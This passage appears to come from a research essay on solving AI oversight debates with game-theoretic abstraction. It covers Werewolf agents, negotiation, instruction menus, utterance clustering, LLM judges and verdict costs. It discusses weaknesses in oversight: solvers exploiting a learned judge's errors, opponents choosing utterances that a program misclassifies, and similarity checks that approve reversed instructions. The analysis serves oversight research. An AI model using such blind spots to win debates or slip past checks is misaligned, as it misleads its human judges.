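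No one seems to have published an attempt to re-solve an oversight debate after an unexpected argument. If a debate has no counterpart to hidden cards, a program might be able to solve the rest of it without the precautions that Coin Toss makes necessary. But the rules permit any statement, so a language model would have to propose the possible replies, and it might leave out the best one. With ten candidate statements per turn and four turns left, there would also be 10,000 endings to judge. An AI judge taking one second per ending would need almost three hours, although many copies could share the work. A human judge taking five minutes per ending would need more than 800 hours.

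Re-solving also has to start at the right moment. A poker program can immediately detect that a $101 bet isn't a $100 bet, but a debate program that assigns every statement to its nearest cluster would have no such signal. If an opponent repeated an old objection with one new and decisive condition, the program would put it in the old cluster and give the prepared reply.

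## Werewolf and negotiation: language games solved in clustered form

In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to solve Werewolf, a party game in which players talk freely, lie and vote, by sorting players' statements into clusters. Their method, Latent Space Policy Optimization (LSPO), is the closest existing test of whether poker-style abstraction works on language.

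### From statements to moves

In the version that Xu and colleagues use, seven players get secret roles. Two are werewolves, who know each other. The other five, a seer, a doctor and three villagers, form the village and each know only their own role. Every night the werewolves choose a victim, the seer learns whether one player is a werewolf, and the doctor protects one player without knowing the werewolves' choice. Every day the survivors speak once each in a fixed order and then vote to eliminate someone. The village wins when both werewolves are out, and the werewolves win when they make up half of the remaining players.

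Votes and night moves are choices from short lists that a solver can use directly, so only the daytime statements need abstraction. LSPO starts by having a language model play 1,000 games against itself. Each time a player has to speak, the model writes three strategically distinct statements, and the program uses one at random. An embedding model then turns every statement into a vector of 1,536 numbers, so that statements with similar meanings should have similar vectors. The program groups the vectors separately for each role with k-means, the algorithm that sorts hold'em hands into buckets. The first round uses three clusters for werewolves and two for every other role.

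Speakers in the resulting game choose a cluster instead of a sentence, and discussions are recorded as lists of clusters. If the werewolves kill a villager on the first night, six players speak the next day, and their choices can combine in only 3 × 3 × 2^4 = 144 ways. Xu and colleagues solve this game with Deep CFR, which uses a neural network to estimate the regrets so the program doesn't have to store them all. Even the clustered game is too large to search completely, so the program plays whole games, returns to the decisions in them, and compares the alternatives only a few moves deep. Beyond that depth, it finishes the game with its existing strategy.

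The program then uses the solution to train the language model. For each speaking turn, it looks up the clusters of the three candidate statements and marks those from better clusters as preferred. Direct Preference Optimization, a standard fine-tuning method, makes the model more likely to write the preferred statements. (Xu and colleagues write that a lower regret makes a statement preferable, but this is presumably a slip, because in their formula a higher regret marks an action that would have earned more.) The tuned model produces new statements, and the program sorts them into one more cluster for each role than before. By the third round there are five clusters for werewolves and four for everyone else.

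The finished agent has an advantage over a poker program that must translate unfamiliar bets, because it is a language model that reads the actual discussion and writes its own reply. The clusters affect it only through its training, but the training preferences depend entirely on them. Two candidate statements in the same cluster have the same regret, so training doesn't favor either one. Five clusters also can't separate accusations against six different players, so the solver must treat some of those accusations as the same move.

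Xu and colleagues inspected the clusters over 100 games. In the first round, the werewolves' statements fell into three clusters: hiding the speaker's role or claiming to be a villager, claiming to be the seer or the doctor, and revealing oneself as a werewolf by mistake. In later rounds the mistakes disappeared, and new clusters appeared for inventing a seer's findings and for defending the other werewolf while casting suspicion on others. The seer at first either kept quiet or revealed its role and shared what it knew. By the third round it also urged all villagers to vote against a strong suspect. These clusters correspond to recognizable plans, but statements that follow the same plan can differ greatly in how convincing they are.

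### Win rates

Xu and colleagues compared LSPO with four other agents, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. The second-best agent comes from *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, in which a language model proposes several statements and a policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses among them. The two weakest agents, ReAct and ReCon, rely on prompts alone.

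The remaining agent imitates Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy, in which one module chooses an intention and another puts it into words. For Werewolf, Xu and colleagues wrote 13 speech acts by hand: say nothing of substance, target one of the seven players, claim one of the four roles, or keep one's role hidden. A trained policy picks one of these acts, and a language model writes the statement that carries it out.

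Each agent played 100 games as the werewolves against a village of LSPO agents, and 100 games as the village against LSPO werewolves.

| Agent | Win rate as werewolves | Win rate as village | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPO | 0.73 ± 0.11 | 0.27 ± 0.11 | 0.50 ± 0.11 |
| Trained choice among proposed statements | 0.69 ± 0.12 | 0.25 ± 0.08 | 0.47 ± 0.10 |
| Cicero-like, 13 speech acts | 0.66 ± 0.06 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.44 ± 0.05 |
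| ReCon | 0.60 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 | 0.38 ± 0.10 |
| ReAct | 0.58 ± 0.15 | 0.16 ± 0.06 | 0.38 ± 0.11 |

LSPO's overall win rate has to be 0.50, because in that row it plays against itself and one side wins every game. If the games are independent, the standard error over 200 games is about 3 percentage points, so LSPO's 53% to 47% lead over the runner-up could easily be chance. Against LSPO, the Cicero-like agent scored below even by about two standard errors, and the agents that rely on prompts by about four. LSPO is therefore clearly better than prompting alone and probably better than the Cicero-like agent's hand-written speech acts, but the evidence that it beats the runner-up is weak.

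The comparison with the Cicero-like agent also doesn't isolate the effect of the clusters, because the two agents differ in their solver and in whether the language model was fine-tuned. Xu and colleagues think the fixed list of acts limited the Cicero-like agent. But LSPO's list was shorter, with at most five moves for any role, so its advantage can't come from having more moves.

Another experiment suggests that solving the clustered game helps. After one round, LSPO won 54% of games as werewolves and 18% as the village. When Xu and colleagues skipped the solver and let GPT-3.5 choose the preferred statements, these rates fell to 38% and 12%. When they kept the solver but didn't fine-tune the model, the rates were 47% and 15%. The margins of error are again wide, from 7 to 16 percentage points.

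Xu and colleagues also varied the number of clusters in a smaller game with one werewolf, one seer and two villagers. After the first round, the werewolf won 13% of games when the method started with one cluster, which treats everything a player says as the same move. It won 22% when the method started with two clusters and 23% with three. After three rounds, all three versions won 24% or 25%. They take this as a sign that their method is robust. But as in poker, similar win rates don't show that an opponent looking for weaknesses would do equally well against all three versions.

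### Opponents who say something else

Exploitability figures appear only for a toy game, rock-paper-scissors with two extra moves called Spock and lizard. At equilibrium, a player chooses each of the five moves with equal probability. An agent that considers only rock, paper and scissors will play each a third of the time. Spock beats rock and scissors but loses to paper, so an opponent who always plays Spock wins two-thirds of the time. LSPO reached the equilibrium in its third round, when its set of moves included all five.

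In practice, the clustered game can't include every possible statement in Werewolf, although Xu and colleagues argue theoretically that it eventually would. Because the number of statements of limited length is finite, the procedure needs at most one round per possible statement. For statements of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that limit is about 10^470 rounds. They ran five, and the win rates levelled off at 76% for the werewolves and 30% for the village. This could mean that the clusters cover everything useful, or just that the model had stopped producing anything new.

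Xu and colleagues warn that even an agent that plays optimally with a limited set of statements could be "easily exploited" by a statement from outside it. However, they did not train an opponent to look for such statements. The four rival agents try to play Werewolf well, but none adapts to how LSPO plays. A Werewolf counterpart to the local best response test in poker would keep the LSPO agent fixed and train another model only to beat it.

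CFR's convergence guarantee doesn't apply to Werewolf because the game has seven players in two teams, and most villagers don't know who their teammates are. Xu and colleagues also add small rewards for surviving a round and voting correctly to the reward for winning, so the payoffs don't sum to zero. Debate avoids these problems because it has only two debaters with opposed interests, but its statements may be harder to cluster. Much of a Werewolf statement's effect comes from the role it claims and the player it accuses, which a short list of moves could record, whereas the effect of an objection in a debate depends on whether its content is correct.

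Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent KTO*, reject the separation of a Werewolf move from its wording and train a language model on individual replies labelled desirable or unacceptable. Two wordings of one accusation can then get different labels, which LSPO does not allow. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) describes agents that choose a structured move first and then turn it into a sentence, which a rewriter can replace. Researchers can therefore change the wording while keeping the move fixed. If rewording changes who wins, the wordings are not strategically equivalent, and a solver that merges them loses strategically relevant information. *Beyond What to Say* (2026) also lets agents choose whether to speak at all, which earlier agents could not do.

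### Earlier work on negotiation

Researchers were separating moves from wording before today's language models. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) built agents that haggled over second-hand goods from Craigslist. Simple rules reduced each message to one of fewer than ten coarse dialogue acts, with a price where needed, such as "propose 150". One component chose the next act, and another used the whole conversation to find a sentence for it, because acts were meant to capture only part of a message's meaning. When agents were trained to get the best price by choosing individual words, three sentences made up 82% of everything they said. Agents trained to choose acts seemed more human to the people who bargained with them. In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2017) had a program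 learn its own codes for messages in a game about dividing books, hats and balls, with 50 codes for each set of items. The program chose codes that helped predict the next message and the eventual deal, whatever the wording, because changing "one" to "two" barely alters a sentence but can alter a deal a lot. Against the same opponent, an agent with these codes averaged 6.57 points, compared with 4.66 for one that skipped the separate training of codes.

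Predicting what follows a message comes closer to testing for strategic equivalence than measuring its similarity to other messages does. LSPO relies on similarity, and Li and Huang found in poker that grouping hands by the similarity of their descriptions gave weak strategies. A program could use Yarats and Lewis's method to learn codes for debate, by predicting the next reply and the judge's verdict. But it would learn from past debates, so two objections could get the same code if they differed only in how they fared against a reply nobody had tried.

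Training against a simulated partner can also teach agents tactics that fail with people. The haggling agents trained to get the best price learned to keep repeating the same offer, because the simulated partner usually gave in after a few turns. Human partners became annoyed, and only 22% of their negotiations with these agents ended in a deal.

### A menu of instructions

LSPO collects statements first and sorts them into moves afterwards. In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) instead define the moves in advance as a menu of instructions to a language model. A player might choose "use an assertive tone", and the model writes a message in that tone. The text sampled from the model counts as a chance event in the game tree, like the deal of a card. Both players read every message, but neither sees which instruction the other chose. A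 second language model reads the finished conversation and assigns the payoffs. CFR can solve the game because the menu, the number of messages and the number of texts sampled at each point are finite.

This restricts what a speaker can choose without merging what a listener hears, since the listener's next instruction can depend on the exact words. It is therefore closer to leaving out bet sizes than to putting hands into buckets. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) formally defines equilibrium for games of this kind. Each player's strategy is a choice of prompt, and at equilibrium neither player can gain by switching to another available prompt, though a prompt outside the set might do better. Such an equilibrium always exists if both players have finite sets of prompts and can choose among them at random.

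Gemp and colleagues tried their method on three kinds of dialogue: scheduling a meeting, trading fruit, and debate. In the debates, one model argues for a statement and the other against it. The statements include "Dogs make better companions than cats" and "Alcohol should be illegal". For each message, a debater chooses one of Aristotle's three modes of persuasion, appealing to reason (logos), the speaker's authority (ethos) or emotion (pathos). A language model judges the validity of the arguments and scores each debater 0 or 1.

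For each kind of dialogue, they generated 200 games and solved them with CFR. They first let both players use the language model without guidance and calculated how much one would gain by switching to the solver's strategy. They then let both players follow the solver's strategy and calculated how much the players could gain by departing from it.

| Dialogue | Moves | Gain from adopting the solver's strategy | Gain from departing from it |
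|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Three modes of persuasion | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Scheduling a meeting | Days of the week | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Trading fruit | Four settings for tone | 0.038 | 0.009 |

If the debate figures are in units of the 0-or-1 score, guidance raised a debater's chance of winning by about 11 percentage points, the largest gain of the three. The low figures in the last column show that the solver came close to an equilibrium of the game it was given. But they count only departures to other instructions on the menu, so they leave out whatever an opponent could gain from an argument that the model would never write under any of those instructions.

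The menu is also too coarse for an oversight debate, because an irrelevant logical point and a decisive one both count as logos. The solver decides when to use logic, but the language model decides which logical argument to make, so the solution is a strategy for mixing rhetorical styles. Most of the statements are also matters of taste or policy with no agreed answer, so the experiment can't show whether better play helps a judge reach the truth.

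The debaters' moves were not always recognizable either. Gemp and colleagues asked a model to identify the mode of persuasion from the finished message. With the smaller of their two PaLM 2 models, it was right for 98% of logos messages, 56% of ethos messages and 61% of pathos messages. With the larger one, which they used for the main experiments, the figures were 96%, 37% and 32%. Guessing would give 33%. Either the debaters ignored many of the instructions or the classifier failed to recognize the mode they used. PaLM 2 dates from 2023, and newer models presumably follow such instructions better.

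Gemp and colleagues checked the model that assigns payoffs in the fruit-trading and meeting games, where they could calculate the correct payoff. Its average error was 6% to 7% of the possible range. They report no such check for the debate judge, and the correct verdict on a topic such as whether dogs make better companions than cats can't be calculated with a formula.

Gemp and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict the solver's choices from an embedding of the conversation, so that a new game would not need solving. They considered players who could pick either a model guided by this network or an unguided one to negotiate for them. At equilibrium, the players pick the guided model about 76% of the time for fruit trading but only 44% for scheduling. The researchers suspect that the embedding captures the tone of a conversation but contains little information about which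 day would be best.

### Adding to the menu

An opponent may do something that is not on a fixed menu, a weakness Xu and colleagues warn about. Gemp and colleagues address this with policy-space response oracles (PSRO), an algorithm that adds moves to the menu as it runs. The program starts with a few instructions, plays them against one another, records the results in a table, and computes an equilibrium of that table. A language model then proposes new instructions. The program tests each proposal against the equilibrium strategy and adds the one that scores best. It repeats this until the search produces nothing new or the designer stops it.

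In fruit trading, the menu of tones began with "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any", and players used "submissive" most often at the first equilibrium. After the search added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic", the equilibrium shifted to a mixture of mainly assertive, angry and enthusiastic messages. In scheduling, it also shifted from "submissive" to assertive and happy messages. Gemp and colleagues show no such run for debate.

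Xu and colleagues point out that PSRO and LSPO both enlarge a small game in stages. LSPO adds a cluster based on what its own model tends to generate, whereas PSRO adds an instruction that did well against the current strategy, so the new instruction is more likely to expose a weakness. But if the language model never generates an instruction that would beat the current strategy, PSRO will not find the weakness. Gemp and colleagues acknowledge that a finite number of steps can never explore all of language.

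They also describe other ways to search for instructions. A program can show the language model the existing instructions ranked by score and ask for better ones, or ask it for new categories of instruction. In a debate, new categories could go beyond style, for example to "give a counterexample" or "challenge the weakest premise". The model would still choose which counterexample to give or which premise to challenge.

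*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) takes this use of language models further by having the model write each new response as a program. Standard PSRO trains a neural network for each response, which can take millions or billions of simulated games. The language model instead receives the rules, a programming interface to the game and a summary of the opponents' strategies in ordinary language, which keeps the prompt short. The summary is also a form of abstraction, and it could leave out a small flaw in an opponent's strategy.

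Language model calls limit how large these menus can become. Each new message in Gemp and colleagues' games requires one, a step they describe as extremely expensive. A debate of four messages, with three modes of persuasion and two sampled texts for each, has 6^4 = 1,296 possible transcripts to write and judge. With ten instructions instead of three, it has 160,000.

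## Clustering debate utterances by the argument they make

To reduce a debate to a tree of arguments, a program must recognize different wordings of the same argument as one move. The comparison with poker below is an inference from the rules of the two games.

### What corresponds to what

| Poker | Debate |
|---|---|
| A bet | An utterance |
| Private cards | Nothing, if both debaters know the same facts |
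| Keeping only a few bet sizes | Letting a debater choose among only a few arguments |
| Putting different hands in one bucket | Treating different utterances by the other side as the same |
| Translating an unfamiliar bet | Assigning a real utterance to a cluster |
| Comparing cards and counting chips | The judge's verdict |

Clustering utterances combines action abstraction for the speaker with information abstraction for the listener. A designer can also use just one of them, as Gemp and colleagues did with menus of instructions that restrict only the speaker.

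Information abstraction changes a debate more fundamentally than it changes poker. Hold'em already has hidden cards, so bucketing only adds to what a player doesn't know. In a standard debate both sides read the whole transcript, so merging utterances hides information that they would have in the real game.

In the vacation debate, suppose Bob has proposed Bali, and Alice can object either that the passport won't arrive in time or that the flights are full. Bob has a good reply to each objection (an expedited passport, or a free seat a day later), but neither reply answers the other objection. In the real debate he hears which objection Alice makes, so he always wins. If a model merges the two objections into "you can't get there in time", Bob has to reply without knowing which one she made. His best strategy is then to choose a reply at random, which wins only half the time. A solver using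 this model would undervalue Bali and might recommend a worse proposal.

The merger also makes the game harder to solve. When both sides see everything, a program can work backward from the verdicts, keeping the speaker's best option at each turn. Once listeners can't tell some utterances apart, this no longer works, and the program needs a method such as CFR.

A designer can remove this ignorance from the model by storing one written sentence for each cluster and letting both sides read it. The problem returns during play, when a real opponent uses a different sentence and the program has to treat it as one of the stored ones, as a poker program does with a bet that isn't in its model. With either design, the program needs a test for whether two utterances make the same argument.

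### Three tests for the same argument

The test that takes the least compute compares embeddings, the kind of vectors that Xu and colleagues used to sort Werewolf statements. The program merges two utterances if the cosine similarity of their vectors (1 if they point the same way) exceeds a threshold. A stricter test is mutual entailment, which merges two utterances only if each implies the other. The third test, strategic equivalence, merges them only if swapping one for the other never changes the result of the debate.

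Only strategic equivalence guarantees that a merger is lossless. If two utterances lead to the same verdict after every continuation, the games that follow them are identical, and a debater loses nothing by answering both in the same way. The opponent can't gain by switching between them either. An equilibrium of the merged game is therefore an equilibrium of the full game. (Some other mergers would also be harmless, for instance where the results differ only after replies that no good debater would give. But a program has to know good play to recognize those.)

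Mutual entailment gives no such guarantee. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether 323 is prime, and the judge can multiply but can't find factors. One debater could say "323 is not prime" or "323 is 17 times 19". Given the rules of arithmetic, each statement implies the other, but the judge can check only the second. Embedding similarity guarantees even less, since it doesn't depend on the judge at all.

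Checking strategic equivalence, however, generally requires the verdicts that a solver was supposed to make unnecessary. In a six-turn debate with ten candidate utterances per turn, five turns follow the opening statement, so comparing two opening statements takes 100,000 verdicts for each. If debaters can use any text of 100 tokens, it takes about 10^2349 for each. Proving that the statements are equivalent requires all of these verdicts, although a single difference proves that they are not. Someone who had all the verdicts could solve the game without clusters by working backward from them.

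In some debate games, an equivalence does follow from the rules, as it does for suits in poker. Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs see the image, claim different digits, and take turns revealing one bright pixel each to a judge, a neural network that sees only the revealed pixels. The order in which they reveal six pixels can't affect the verdict, so a solver can merge all 720 orders without loss. If the digit has 100 bright pixels, this reduces about 858 billion sequences to 1.2 billion sets of pixels. A judge who reads sentences may react to their order, tone and wording, and no rule specifies which differences a solver can ignore.

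### What embeddings merge

Sentence encoders tend to place sentences about the same subject close together, even if the sentences contradict each other. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) compared correct answers to factual questions with copies that changed only the key fact. The average cosine similarity across 1,000 such pairs was 0.91. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of two long sentences about grant funding that differ only in the words "very well". Their similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

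Embedding models have similar trouble with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 of them on matching texts by their numerical details. They were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%.

A small change is also harder to detect in a longer text. In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) gave 14 embedding models a foreign-language text and two English versions of it, one with a single change of meaning. The change was a negation, a swap of who did what to whom, an antonym, or a broader term such as "bird" for "penguin". A model passed if it placed the unchanged version closer to the foreign text. Negation was the easiest change to detect. When the texts were paragraphs instead of single sentences, accuracy fell by 15% to 16%, although only one sentence had changed. A debater's turn is often a paragraph, and changing "all" to "most" or altering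 one step of a proof is a similarly small edit. An encoder would presumably miss many such changes.

Moving the threshold may not help. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a component of an AI agent system that was meant to detect when a rewrite changed an instruction. The component raised an alarm if the similarity between the old and new text fell below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it caught none of them. Their lowest similarity was 0.832, and changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" gave a similarity of 0.96.

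A higher threshold would have caught some of these changes but also rejected faithful rewrites, many of which scored lower. Changing one word can reverse an instruction, whereas restating it in fresh language changes nearly all the words. In one of Frias's two test sets, every rewrite that weakened "must" to "should" scored as more similar to the original than any faithful rewrite. A debate program that relied on such scores would separate paraphrases and merge an argument with its opposite.

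Frias also built a balanced test in which paraphrases and reversals shared about the same number of words with the original. The two best encoders did much better on this test, rating the paraphrase as more similar to the original than the reversal 79% to 90% of the time. So some embeddings contain information about meaning, but similarity in wording easily hides it. The tests are small, with ten pairs for each condition, and one person labelled them.

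Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder for the task that reads the question together with each answer. In training, they treated any two correct answers to a question as equivalent, and a correct and an incorrect answer as different. Using this encoder in existing methods for detecting wrong answers improved results in 120 of 126 comparisons. This training rule would not carry over to debate, because two arguments for the correct answer can be entirely different moves, and because a debate is supposed to help the judge find out which answer is correct.

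### Grouping by mutual entailment

Researchers developed entailment clustering to detect answers that language models make up. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a measure called semantic entropy. To compute it, a program asks a model the same question several times, groups answers that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. A wide spread suggests that the model is guessing. Two answers go in the same group if a second model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" can be grouped together. On 300 hand-labelled pairs of answers, this test was 92.7% accurate for one set of questions and 95.5% for another.

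Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, found that semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for an entropy that counted every wording separately. They also suggest that a similar method could serve as a form of cross-examination in debate, by checking whether a model's answers stay the same when a question is rephrased.

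Mutual entailment often separates answers that belong in the same group. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", although the exact day was probably irrelevant to the question. Hoche and colleagues tested a standard entailment model on 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and a much longer sentence. The pairs' average similarity score was only 0.29.

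For a game solver, separating equivalent utterances is a safer error than merging different ones. It makes the game larger, but the solver can still choose a separate reply to each utterance. Entailment models make both errors. Frias tested one on telling altered instructions from faithful rewrites. It scored 0.83 on the first set of texts (guessing scores 0.5), but only 0.53 on texts from a separate writing session.

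Even with 92.7% accuracy, a program would put at least one utterance in the wrong cluster in about 37% of six-turn debates, assuming its errors were independent. This estimate also assumes ordinary utterances, but an opponent who knows how the program sorts utterances can choose one that it will sort wrongly, as with bet sizes in poker.

Debate turns are also longer than trivia answers and usually contain several claims. Two turns might share four claims and differ on a fifth. Farquhar and colleagues ran into this problem with short biographies, so they split each biography into factual claims and tested each claim separately. An argument is harder to split because its force depends on which claims support which.

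Key point analysis, a method for summarizing many short arguments on a topic, groups them more coarsely by matching each to one of a few summary sentences. This is useful for reporting what a large group of people thinks. But two arguments that match the same key point can rest on different evidence, so a reply may refute one but not the other. A solver that used key points as moves could not represent that reply properly.

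All of these methods can only group utterances that somebody has collected. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) calculate how easily a sample misses a meaning, assuming that the second most common meaning is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. Under this assumption, ten samples can be expected to miss at least one meaning if there are more than four, and the rarest of 100 meanings would turn up only about once in 500 samples.

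McCabe and colleagues also adapt a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If n samples fall into k clusters, and f of those clusters contain only one sample, the estimated total number of clusters is k × n / (n − f). For example, if ten sampled objections fall into five clusters, three of which have a single member, the estimate is 5 × 10 / 7, or about seven. A designer could use this to decide whether to keep sampling, but the formula doesn't identify the two missing objections or show whether either would decide the debate.

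### Judges who react to wording

Even if a program groups utterances perfectly by the argument they make, the abstraction is lossy if the judge reacts differently to two wordings of the same argument. Suppose the judge sides with Alice 60% of the time when she words an objection one way and 45% when she words it another way. A solver that treats the two wordings as one move might value it at their average, 52.5%, and choose a different argument that wins 55% of the time, although Alice would do better with the first wording of the objection.

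Recent work on language models as judges gives reasons to take this seriously, though it varies the judge's instructions and not the arguments. In *JudgeSense* (2026), the judge assesses each of 880 items twice, under two differently worded instructions that ask for the same decision. The items include statements to check for accuracy and pairs of responses to compare. The paper notes that a judge can agree well with people on average and still change its verdict on individual items when the instruction changes. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) scores the same answer under five similarly worded instructions, and has a model predict from one instruction whether the score it produces will match at least three of the five.

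A similar experiment could test whether the wording of an argument changes the verdict. A researcher would take a finished debate, paraphrase one utterance, and ask the judge for a new verdict. *JudgeSense* notes, for instructions, that a judge can also give different verdicts on identical text. The researcher would therefore have to run both versions many times and check whether the verdict differs more often between the two versions than between repeats of the same version.

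A designer could also change the real debate so that wording no longer matters. A language model would rewrite each utterance in a standard form, and the judge would see only the rewritten version. Two utterances with the same standard form would be strategically equivalent, because the judge could not tell them apart. But if the rewriter dropped an important condition from an objection, the judge would never see that condition, so the loss would affect the debate itself as well as the solver's model of it.

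### TreeDebater

*Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes TreeDebater, a system that prepares trees of arguments before a debate and looks up entries in them as the debate goes on. It takes part in competitive debates on topics such as whether labour unions are good for economic growth, and each side gives an opening, a rebuttal and a closing statement. The side that changes more of the audience's votes wins, and there is no correct answer to compare the result with.

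For each main claim it might make, TreeDebater builds a rehearsal tree. A language model writes several counterarguments to the claim, then replies to each counterargument, and so on to a fixed depth. Two small models score how strongly each argument attacks the one before it and how well it supports the earlier argument on its own side. The system then calculates the strength of every argument from the bottom of the tree upward:

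strength = own score − γ × strength of the best counterargument,

where γ is a discount, because the opponent may not pursue the point.

Suppose a claim scores 0.8, γ is 0.5, and the two possible counterarguments score 0.6 and 0.5. With one step of lookahead, the stronger counterargument reduces the claim's strength to 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. If a reply to that counterargument scores 0.7, the counterargument's strength falls to 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.25. The other counterargument now weakens the claim more, reducing its strength to 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55.

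During the debate, TreeDebater records each claim, attack and reply in a second tree, which it uses to list the points it could make next. For each point, it compares embeddings to find the closest match in the rehearsal trees, and accepts that match if the cosine similarity is at least 0.8. A language model then writes the speech using the retrieved arguments and their strength scores, and revises it after feedback from a simulated audience.

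People who compared single speeches preferred TreeDebater's to those of an earlier system, Agent4Debate. TreeDebater won 50% of the comparisons and lost 20% when both systems used DeepSeek-V3, and won 45% and lost 28% when both used Gemini 2.0 Flash. In full debates with Gemini, 46% of votes shifted towards TreeDebater and 13% towards Agent4Debate. With DeepSeek, the figures were 40% and 30%. These tests were small, covering four topics with Gemini and seven with DeepSeek, with three listeners per debate. On four of the seven topics, the same side won whichever system argued it. Some listeners found TreeDebater's emotional tone convincing, but others marked it down, and one complained that a rebuttal was "too mean".

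TreeDebater shows that a program can prepare a useful part of a debate in advance. Its rehearsal trees contained material for more than half of the points that came up as possible moves. But this figure counts a point as prepared if its embedding is close enough to a stored one, with a cutoff of 0.8, so it may include points that resemble a stored argument but differ in substance. Frias tested an answer-checking component that used the same cutoff with other encoders, and it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers. A false match does less harm in TreeDebater than in a poker-style program, because the language model can use the opponent's actual words when it writes a reply.

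The system does not compute an equilibrium. The strength score assumes that the opponent will choose the best counterargument in the tree, but the tree contains only counterarguments that the language model generated. The models that supply the scores are also unreliable. Wang and colleagues trained them on human ratings of arguments as impactful, somewhat impactful or not impactful, and the models chose the right category 67% of the time for support and 72% for attacks. Those ratings measure how impressive an argument seems, and a well-rehearsed false argument can seem impressive. An oversight debate needs to reward arguments that lead the judge to the right answer.

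### The number of verdicts

Even if a designer could cluster utterances satisfactorily, a six-turn debate would have 10^6 possible endings with 10 clusters per turn and 10^12 with 100. Neither number is large for a modern solver, but someone has to judge each ending.

| | 10 clusters per turn | 100 clusters per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Endings | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| AI judge, one second each | 12 days | 32,000 years |
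| Human judge, five minutes each | 42 working years | 42 million working years |

At one verdict per ending, many copies of an AI judge could give a million verdicts but probably not a trillion. If the judge's verdicts vary, estimating a debater's chance of winning to within about 10 percentage points takes around 100 verdicts per ending, which would raise the million to 100 million. A model that writes a new utterance for every position in the tree would also have to write about 1.1 million utterances for the smaller game.

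If both debaters see the whole transcript in the model, a program can avoid judging every ending by using alpha-beta pruning. This method, used in chess programs, skips a line of play once it is clear that one side would never allow it. If the program always tries the strongest argument first, it needs only 1,999 verdicts with 10 clusters per turn and about 2 million with 100. In practice it would need more, because it doesn't know in advance which argument is strongest. A designer who merges the utterances a listener hears can no longer use the method in this form, because the listener no longer knows exactly what has been said.

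Irving and colleagues reduced the number of verdicts by sampling when they tested debate on handwritten digits. Before each move, their program explored 10,000 possible continuations and had the judge evaluate the result of each. They also repeated the game three times for each of the nine false digits that the dishonest player could claim, so the six-pixel version took about 1.6 million evaluations per image. The judge recognized 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but the honest player won 88.9% of the debates. So many evaluations were possible because the judge was a small neural network that could assess a few pixels very quickly.

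For natural-language debates, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human judge's verdicts, so that people need to judge only some of the debates. A solver would tend to exploit the model's errors, because it searches for whatever wins according to the model. Suppose the model mistakes a losing argument for a winning one 1% of the time. If a debater has ten losing arguments, there is about a 10% chance that the model will approve at least one of them, and the solver will choose it. The opponent can try to expose the mistake in later turns, but the same model also judges those turns.

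Poker researchers can run a very large computation because they need to do it only once. Bowling and colleagues' strategy for limit hold'em works for every hand of the game. Werewolf also keeps the same rules and roles from game to game, so Xu and colleagues could reuse their clusters. In an oversight debate, each new question brings new arguments, replies and verdicts. Buhl and colleagues imagine asking an AI system research questions that would each take a person 5 to 15 days of work, such as how to improve a particular method for training a model. General moves like "challenge the weakest premise" would apply to many of these questions, but a solver would still have to find out how well each move works on each question. For 10,000 questions, even the version with 10 clusters per turn would need 10 billion verdicts without pruning.

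## A small debate in which merging hides the decisive objection

Merging utterances can remove the argument that decides a debate, even if unlimited verdicts are available and a program puts every utterance in the right cluster. The following examples are hypothetical, with payoffs chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Ten objections to a patch

Alice claims that a code patch is safe, and Bob, the critic, can make one objection. The patch copies a user's input into a 64-byte block of memory. It rejects any input longer than 64 bytes. Otherwise, it copies the input and adds one zero byte to mark the end. An input of exactly 64 bytes passes the check, but the patch then writes 65 bytes and overwrites whatever comes after the block. This off-by-one error makes Alice's claim false.

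Bob can object that the length check is inadequate, naming one of ten input lengths on which he says it fails: 0, 1, 8, 16, 32, 48, 63, 64, 65 or 128 bytes. The objection about 64 bytes wins. Alice can refute the other nine, because shorter inputs leave room for the zero byte and the check rejects longer ones. Bob can also object that tests are missing, which leads the judge to reject the patch 40% of the time. He scores +1 if the judge rejects the patch and −1 if the judge accepts it.

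In the full game, Bob names 64 bytes and always wins. Suppose a designer merges the ten length objections into one cluster and gives it the average payoff of its members, (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. The objection about missing tests has a higher expected payoff, 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the solver picks it for Bob, and Alice's false claim wins 60% of the time. More computation would not help, because this is already the exact solution of the merged game.

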